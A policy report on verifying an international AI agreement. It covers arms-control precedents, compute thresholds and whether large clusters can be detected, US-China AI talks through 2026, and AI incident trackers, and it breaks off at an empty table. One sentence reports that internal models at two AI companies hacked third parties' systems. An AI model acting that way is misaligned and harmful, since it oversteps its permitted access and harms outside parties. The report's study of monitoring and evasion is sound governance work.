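# Existing AI data sources compared with what verifying an international AI agreement would require

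## What is treaty verification, and which AI data exist today?

Verification is how the parties to an agreement get evidence that the others are keeping it. No international agreement currently limits the development of advanced artificial intelligence, but several groups already collect data on AI. Volunteers log accidents involving AI, a few governments require developers to report on their largest models, officials keep lists of AI systems, and researchers measure data centres using satellite images. None of them started collecting this data to verify a treaty. How useful it would be for that purpose depends on what verification requires, and nearly all the experience with verification comes from arms control.

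### Declarations, inspections and national technical means

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with numbers and locations. Such a list is called a declaration, a party's own formal report of what it has or does. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check the counts, watched the missiles being destroyed, and for years kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

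Inspectors could go only where the treaty allowed. Elsewhere, each side relied on national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own ways of observing others from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The treaty forbade interference with these. It also gave a party six hours, on request, to open the garage roofs at certain mobile-missile bases so that the other side's satellites could see inside. Such images made cross-checks possible, meaning comparisons of one source with another that does not depend on it. Without cross-checks, each side would have had to take the other's declarations on trust.

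The treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a forbidden cruise missile, it relied on its own intelligence, much of which stayed secret. Russia denied the accusation, the two sides argued for years, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. National technical means may well have detected the breach, but they produced little evidence that the United States was willing to share.

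### Why most proposals count chips

It is less obvious what an AI treaty would count. Trained models and research ideas leave little for an inspector to examine. A trained model is a file of numbers that fits on a few storage drives, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Research ideas spread through papers and the people who know them.

Most proposals for monitoring AI start with computing power, or "compute", because it comes from chips, which are physical objects that can be counted. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced chips. The chips are housed in data centres the size of several football pitches, with cooling equipment on the roof and a high-capacity power line.

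The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers (a single multiplication, say). Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into making a model. An outsider who knows the hardware can estimate it with a short formula:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. The conversion is rough because it usually ignores differences in memory and in how fast chips exchange data.

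An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might achieve 40% of that in a large training run. At this rate, 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach 10^26 FLOP. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A building like that is hard to hide entirely. A site with 300,000 H100 equivalents would finish the same run in under ten days, and the largest sites have passed that size. An observer who notices the building would still have to work out what it was used for during a particular week.

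A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal or treaty duty applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations) for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones) uses 10^26. A threshold is useful because two governments can agree on a number without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. But compute is only a proxy for a model's abilities. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same abilities, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, to reach a given ability with much less compute than the stronger model needed.

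### Where the diplomacy stands in December 2026

The two countries that matter most for any limit, the United States and China, have been talking about AI on and off for three years. According to Fudan University, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a government dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. It does not seem to have gone well. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, which was a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Brookings says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Fudan says it focused on AI risks and global governance.

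The present talks date from President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides the letter's case into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and the option to pace it is a good answer to those risks. IFP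 finds empirical support for the first claim and thinks the other two rest more on qualitative argument. It still recommends preparing, because the possible harms are serious and because a political backlash against AI could otherwise lead to badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies had disclosed in July that internal models had hacked third parties' systems. The companies paused training new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training. Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, but neither company introduced a formal pause of its own.

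The signatories did not define "pacing", and the definition makes a large difference to verification. IFP suggests identifying the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm, setting thresholds for them, and moving a company's chips and staff to other work once it crosses one, such as serving customers or research that makes further automation safer. That may be better policy than a flat cap on training compute, but it would be much harder to check from outside, because a data centre looks much the same, and can draw much the same power, whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running automated researchers.

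Six of IFP's 23 recommendations concern verification technology. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. It also proposes hardware testbeds, prize competitions, government research programmes and one "fully verifiable data center". IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor compute abroad, which would be national technical means for AI. Most of this work has yet to be done, so if governments signed an agreement next month, their inspectors would have to start with data that others already collect.

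Governments are not close to signing an international AI agreement. On 8 September, shortly before the first round of the new dialogue, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of stopping: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television, if Washington wanted to talk about rules, it must first show that they bound American companies equally, with disclosure and third-party audits. Observers widely read the post as setting out Beijing's conditions. Each government was in effect making its own restraint depend on the other's, a problem that verification is meant to ease. The Center for American Progress, which reports both statements, still urged the two countries to discuss pacing but told readers not to expect a treaty.

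The round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The title's "first" means the first under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva meeting came two years earlier. Days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts told the broadcaster that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

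The incident channel is the closest thing to a declaration that the talks have produced, and its terms are still open. Negotiators had yet to settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), a preview of the November round by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. They would first need a common definition of a major risk. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said such specifics were postponed because time ran short in September.

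Bessent described the American aims in similar but softer terms on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

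Shenzhen did produce one concrete result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise is about how armed forces use software, so counting chips or data centres would not show whether either side was keeping it. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Rented chips would also complicate any future treaty, because a count of the hardware inside China would miss them.

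It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), appeared on 24 November with a caption that still said the round was due that month. Abiri proposed that the US and China next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing they have announced so far obliges either country to limit a training run, declare a data centre or admit an inspector.

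### Four kinds of data that already exist

The existing sources of data on AI fall into four families, each with its own purpose.

Incident trackers are databases of harms or near-harms involving AI. Their editors compile them mostly from news reports. The founders of the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, wanted developers to learn from past failures the way airlines learn from crashes.

Legal reporting duties tied to training compute are newer. The EU and California laws require developers to publish or submit information about any model that crosses the compute threshold. Legislators wrote these laws to protect people in their own jurisdictions, and the laws apply only to companies that do business there.

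Registries are official lists in which companies or public bodies must enter AI systems, models or facilities. China's internet regulator keeps one for algorithms and generative AI services, mainly to control what the public sees online. European registries have other aims, such as protecting people from unfair automated decisions or tracking how much electricity data centres use.

Independent researchers compile datasets from public evidence, without legal powers or developers' cooperation. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate the compute used for individual models and the capacity of large data centres. It aims to help people understand and forecast AI progress.

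Governments built a dedicated network, the International Monitoring System, to verify the nuclear test-ban treaty. An AI agreement may instead be able to use data gathered for other purposes, but only if those data are collected under a legal mandate, cover Chinese and other non-Western developers, continue across changes of government, arrive in time to act on, and allow independent cross-checks.

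## What must monitoring data do to support a treaty?

The International Monitoring System (IMS) detects nuclear explosions for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996. The CTBTO in Vienna runs the network and distributes its data to member states. The IMS sets a high standard for AI data sources, although it has gaps too.

### How the test-ban network works

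The CTBTO's full network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90 percent of these facilities are already running (CTBTO, *The International Monitoring System*). By the end of 2025, the organisation had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Work on 13 stations had not begun.

The stations use four technologies. The 170 seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground. Eleven hydroacoustic stations pick up sound waves in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations pick up sound in the air that is too low-pitched for people to hear. These three technologies can show where and when something exploded, but they cannot reliably show that the explosion was nuclear. To check whether it was, 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles or gases.

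Local institutions operate the stations under contract. Each station adds a digital signature to its data, and devices on the equipment housings reveal tampering. The data travel by satellite and cable to Vienna, where software works out which signals from different stations belong to the same event. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* gives the timetable for reports to member states. Automatic lists of events arrive one, four and six hours after an explosion or earthquake, each drawing on more stations than the last. Analysts correct the results and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radioactive evidence takes longer because the wind can take weeks to carry it to a station. A reviewed report follows about three days after a station collects a sample, and analysts use weather data to trace the air back to its possible source.

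Every member state has a right to the CTBTO's raw data and analysis. Each government, not the CTBTO, decides whether a state has broken the treaty, and a government that distrusts the CTBTO's analysts can have its own scientists examine the same recordings. The United States had no comparable shared data to offer in 2014, when it accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty based on intelligence it would not publish.

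The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The whole organisation's budgets from 1997 to 2025 total about $3.1 billion, including $139 million for 2025, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Around 80 percent of the total went to verification, including some $558 million for installing and upgrading stations. In 2024, average data availability ranged from 84 percent for the auxiliary seismic stations to 98 percent for the infrasound stations, so the system needs more stations than any single detection requires.

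The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is stronger technically than legally. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and by August 2025 nine of them had not. Until all 44 do, no state can demand the on-site inspections meant to settle doubtful cases.

### A training run sends no shock wave

An underground explosion sends seismic waves far beyond the borders of the country that set it off, so stations elsewhere would record it even if that country switched off its own. The only outward signs of a training run are heat and electricity use, which other jobs on the same chips also produce. To learn what a busy data centre is running, an observer needs records or access that the operator can refuse to provide.

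Even electricity use doesn't clearly identify an AI data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts around the clock, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements. The local utility would notice a customer of that size, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines would show much the same pattern of use.

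People who want an international AI agency usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the IAEA's authority rests on physical measurement. Its inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and find traces of fissile material, but AI capabilities offer nothing similar to measure. This objection applies most strongly to a treaty that limits what models can do. It applies less to a treaty on compute, because inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges, though they cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it sat idle or took part in a forbidden run last month.

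### How the IAEA checks one source against another

The IAEA's methods are still instructive because the agency also has to deal with states that decide what to show. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 of the agency's tools. The agency sorts its information into three streams: what a state reports about itself, what the agency's own staff collect (mainly through inspections), and everything else, including news, scientific papers and what other governments pass on.

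The IAEA checks each stream of data against the others. Suppose a fuel plant files a physical inventory listing, an itemised account of its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors visit, take their own measurements and compare the two. If material is missing, the plant has lost it or someone has diverted it. Neither the listing nor the visit would reveal a second plant that the state never mentioned, but a trade journal or shipping record might. The IAEA keeps a database that collects such items automatically and refreshes them twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard each entry. The agency uses all three streams to draw a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Krawec attributes the system's success to the overlap between them.

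For AI, Krawec rates a database of open sources as highly feasible because anyone can build one without permission. Voluntary reporting by developers scores in the middle. A hardware inventory, the counterpart of the plant's listing, scores low because no international body has the power to demand one. The easiest tools to build are therefore the ones the IAEA relies on least. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar ranking by a different method. It describes six largely independent ways of verifying rules on large-scale computing: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. It includes satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

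Existing AI data fill the IAEA's three streams unevenly. Incident trackers and independent datasets belong in the third stream, "everything else". Reporting laws and registries resemble the first, except that companies report to their own regulators and no foreign government has a right to the filings. The second stream is empty because no international inspector collects data about AI.

### Who has done the inspecting

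Whether that gap needs a new institution depends partly on how many countries join. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases and used an institution's inspectors in 4.9 percent. Treaties with many parties used an institution's inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases. Their explanation is that two governments can arrange mutual visits more easily than a hundred can, and that a violator has more trouble dismissing a neutral body's findings as politics.

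Institutions also relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and sensor networks, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Two-party treaties relied more on national technical means. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interfering with those means come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment.

These figures come from a two-day research event and describe what negotiators agreed to, not what caught violators. They suggest that if a Chinese-American agreement followed precedent, each side would rely on its own satellites and inspectors and have little need of a public dataset. Shared data matter more in a wider treaty, where most members have no spy satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a wider treaty that relies mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections to follow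 up anomalies. They also want certain anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because in past treaties states have not formally challenged violators backed by a great power.

They see other difficulties in applying weapons verification to AI. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The chemical weapons treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so fast that AI inspectors would have to keep revising theirs. IAEA inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, a fraction of what AI companies pay the people best able to inspect AI.

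### Five requirements

The nuclear cases suggest what to ask of a source before governments rely on it.

| Requirement | A source passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | a law or treaty obliges someone to supply the data and punishes false or missing entries | the data depend on goodwill, leaks or press coverage |
| Coverage | it would record a large training run in China, or anywhere else with enough chips, as reliably as one in the United States | it misses a country whose developers could break the rule |
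| Continuity | no single government, funder or company could end it or redefine what it measures | an election, an order or a budget cut in one country could do so |
| Timeliness | the data reach the other parties before anyone could complete a breach | the data arrive after the forbidden run could have finished |
| Cross-checks | other parties can see the entries and test them against evidence with a separate origin | its entries rest on the same company statements as the evidence used to check them, or outsiders cannot see them |

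Even the IMS would not fully meet all of these requirements. Of its 89 host states, 50 have signed an agreement with the CTBTO on the facilities they host, and only 42 of those agreements are in force. Stations in the other countries operate without the protection of an agreement in force. The IMS does better on continuity because 187 signatory states make up the commission that directs it, though political shocks have tested that arrangement too.

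Monitoring data has to cover more than the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Such estimates go out of date quickly, but they suggest how soon a gap in coverage could matter.

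The IAEA has a workable definition of timeliness. Its detection time is the longest delay it can tolerate between a diversion and its discovery. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says this should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into weapon parts. The agency may accept a longer delay in a state where it has already concluded that there are no undeclared materials or activities. For AI, the equivalent is the length of the shortest training run that would break the rule, because once the run has ended, the owner can copy the model to places no inspector knows about. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, that is under ten days at the largest sites. The CTBTO's two-day bulletin would be quick enough, but quarterly filings or a yearly review on the IAEA's model would not.

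A cross-check depends more on whether its sources got their information independently than on how many sources there are. Three databases that all take a figure from the same press release amount to one source. Seismic waves and radioactive gas together are good evidence of a nuclear test because they reach monitoring stations by different routes, and faking one would not fake the other.

A source can be valuable without meeting every requirement for supporting a treaty. The IAEA's open-source database has no legal mandate, but it is valuable partly because the states under review do not decide what goes into it. Sources with a strong mandate tend to rely on data filed by the party that has something to hide.

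### The rule decides how good the data must be

How demanding these tests are depends on what the parties promise. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses a deliberately demanding reference case, in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. These runs remain legal so long as the parties declare and monitor them. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for limited access to a site if it found discrepancies. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

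This arrangement provides only advance warning: each side learns what the other is about to train, but neither has to stop. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still a useful one. It makes sense only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent, because a government that expected to gain a permanent lead would have no reason to announce its next training run.

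Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Some models that were already public when they wrote had exceeded the proposed limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Verifiers would have to locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what all of them were doing.

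Both rules fail if a party can train in secret, so both need two separate kinds of proof, as Baker and colleagues describe. The first is that declared uses of compute are what the party says they are. The second is that there are no undeclared uses, which means accounting for the chips in known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden ones. Proving that there are no undeclared uses is harder, and it gets harder as the threshold falls. The table shows how long a single cluster would need to reach three thresholds, assuming H100s run at 40 percent of peak speed. The descriptions of larger sites draw on Koopmanschap and Barten.

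| Cluster (H100e) | What shows from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | a very large site with heavy cooling | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | cooling plant far too big for the building | 3 days | 1 month | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100 | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |
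| 16 | nothing; two servers in a room | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The evidence for this cut-off is thin, since it comes from one open-source classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the cut-off assumes that nobody is trying to hide. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

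With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, then, a cheat who wants to finish within a few months needs a site that outsiders have a fair chance of seeing. With a threshold of 10^24, the cheat could exceed it in a month in an unremarkable building. Scher and colleagues cannot count on satellites to spot a small cluster, so they set their limit at 16 chips, which would bring almost every cluster under monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, four of which name a threshold above which training runs would be banned. Those thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so whether today's data are good enough depends on which treaty they would have to support.

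Verifying a cap also requires better evidence about ordinary, legal data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research explains that most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so operators who claim only to be serving customers have to prove that they aren't training models. Inspectors could audit logs, rerun a sample of the work on hardware that both sides trust, or look for the power and network patterns typical of training. MIRI warns that close attention to large sites would encourage violators to spread a training run across many small ones.

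### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

More access would solve most of these problems, but governments have long refused it. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have settled real doubts, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not technical calculations. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

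The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a general theory from this problem. In their model one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Cheating does not pay as long as

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. A secret effort costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ, and G is how much better off the cheat is after succeeding than after getting caught. The left-hand side is the reward for compliance that the cheat stands to lose. The most the monitoring side could offer as that reward is S, the value the deal creates for the two sides together. The cheat loses the reward if the effort succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ, and the cheat loses the reward then too.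 The factor δ, a little below one, discounts the future. The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, because τ has to be higher if cheating works faster or brings a larger prize.

There is also a maximum level of access, because inspectors who can see whether a base holds banned weapons may also see how to attack it. Above that level, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and the monitored state, knowing this, refuses. An agreement is possible only if the minimum level of access is below the maximum. The model implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

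Coe and Vaynman's cases fit this well. In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also handled his personal security, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed inspectors even after the programmes had stopped. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but never agreed to limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections to verify. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. The INF Treaty succeeded after American negotiators gave up their demand to inspect anywhere at any time. At the Soviet missile factory, they settled for a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type and revealed no technical details of the others.

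AI is a bad case by these standards. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be severe when the restricted activity resembles a civilian one and when other secrets sit at the same site. The machines an inspector would want to examine in a data centre hold the developer's models, training data and code, and often its customers' data. It would help to have a device like the INF sensor that reports only whether a forbidden run took place. The monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to work in roughly this way, but many of them do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker. Daley adds that progress in AI could make the problem worse, because better analysis would extract more of the developer's secrets, as well as more evidence of cheating, from a narrow set of records.

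Gathering data from outside avoids much of this conflict because the monitored state does not have to let anyone in. The battleship treaties relied on such data and held for over a decade. But a battleship took years to build, which gave rivals time to notice and respond, whereas a large training run can finish in days.

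## Could AI incident trackers reveal a breach?

Incident trackers, which also rely on data gathered from outside, are a poor way to catch a breach of a treaty on AI development. They record harm, and a developer can finish a forbidden training run without harming anyone. An incident might still occasionally expose an undeclared model.

### From a news story to a database entry

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, when no law required anyone to report accidents involving AI. The editors therefore collected cases notorious enough to appear in the popular or research press, according to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*.

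Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Human editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and whether it belongs with an existing incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. By mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1828.

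Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named contributors had submitted about half of all the incidents in the database by May 2024. Which incidents get recorded therefore depends on what those few people happen to read. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led him to search older local coverage. Kosovo then accounted for a conspicuous share of the 148 incidents added between May and July. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

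The delay between an incident and its listing varies widely. A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, and the database listed the crash within five days. On the day it added the crash, it also added a Taiwanese romance scam whose suspects prosecutors had indicted ten weeks earlier. At least 47 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch took place before 2026.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is short of money. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reported that the database's hosting costs jumped in December 2025, when traffic outgrew the servers' free capacity. McGregor was looking for sponsors among firms that sell compliance services because he doubted that philanthropies were suited to paying for maintenance.

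The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, takes an almost fully automated approach with its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
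2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label becomes the label for the event.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as country, severity and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets. It then checks whether AIM already has the event.

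The software runs daily on events that are one to four days old. That would be quick enough to catch even a ten-day training run, if the run made the news. The OECD does not verify the articles. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the project.

On 3 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, which makes it by far the largest tracker. That count is somewhat inflated. For example, the monitor listed Elon Musk telling interviewers that AI might cause human extinction as one of the previous day's hazards, and classified the type of harm as "death". Articles that appear more than four days after an event can also create a second entry for it, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

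The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope that includes misleading marketing and environmental damage. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader "issues" in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) used 1,478 of its entries. Anyone can submit a case for review, and the results go into a public spreadsheet, but only premium members can see the data on harms.

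The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from AIID. Its researchers use a language model to rate the severity of each harm and classify it by cause and type of risk. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how reliable such ratings are. Two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight language models agreed with the experts' joint verdict less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model matched the human level of agreement. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but a severity rating on which two experts barely agree would be a weak basis for accusing another government of a breach. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded one researcher's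 work on the project, with support from Coefficient Giving.

The four trackers provide much less evidence for verification than four independent sources would, because MIT's tracker repeats AIID's evidence and the other three often rely on the same newspapers.

### What the press does not see

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM and removed duplicates and non-events, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It could compare 1,901 of these with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of these 1,901 incidents, and half of the 1,901 involved a kind of risk that the company had not disclosed either before or after the incident.

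McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies have a good reason not to disclose incidents. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a detailed written account of what went wrong, and courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. He had hoped that companies and governments would build a shared pool of incident data, but eight years later they have not. AIID has also tried attaching developers' own responses to its entries, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few official responses.

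Far more incidents are recorded when the law requires companies to report them. The US road safety regulator requires certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. In its records for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,021 crashes that caused injury or property damage, up from 537 in 2024. The 2025 figure equals about 70 percent of the number of incidents AIID had collected, across all kinds of AI, since it began.

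Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person willing to report it, an editor or program must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. Some incidents are lost at each stage, and the losses compound. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user passes these filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English will probably never appear in the database.

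The share of entries by country reflects these filters. In Agarwal and Nene's count of AIAAIC entries in May 2024, the United States accounted for 46.9 percent, the United Kingdom for 6.5 percent and China for 5.9 percent. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries, home to more than 1.5 billion people, accounted for about 1.3 percent of incidents in AIM and 4.2 percent in AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Language partly explains these shares. AIM, AIAAIC and AIID all rely mainly on English-language sources, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), although some AIID contributors use machine translation to search sources in other languages.

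The low figure for China matters most for detecting a breach. Atherton's batch does include Chinese cases, such as a robotaxi that struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou and a humanoid robot that kicked a boy at a demonstration in Xinjiang, but both happened in front of witnesses. An accident inside a Chinese AI laboratory would reach the trackers only through a leak or an official statement.

### What companies must report by law

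Legal reporting duties could reveal incidents that journalists never hear about. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific incident-reporting duties only in the European Union, California and New York, whose law takes effect in 2027. China's rules cover all kinds of cybersecurity incidents, so they apply to AI companies much as they do to banks.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives it | Published? |
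|---|---|---|---|---|
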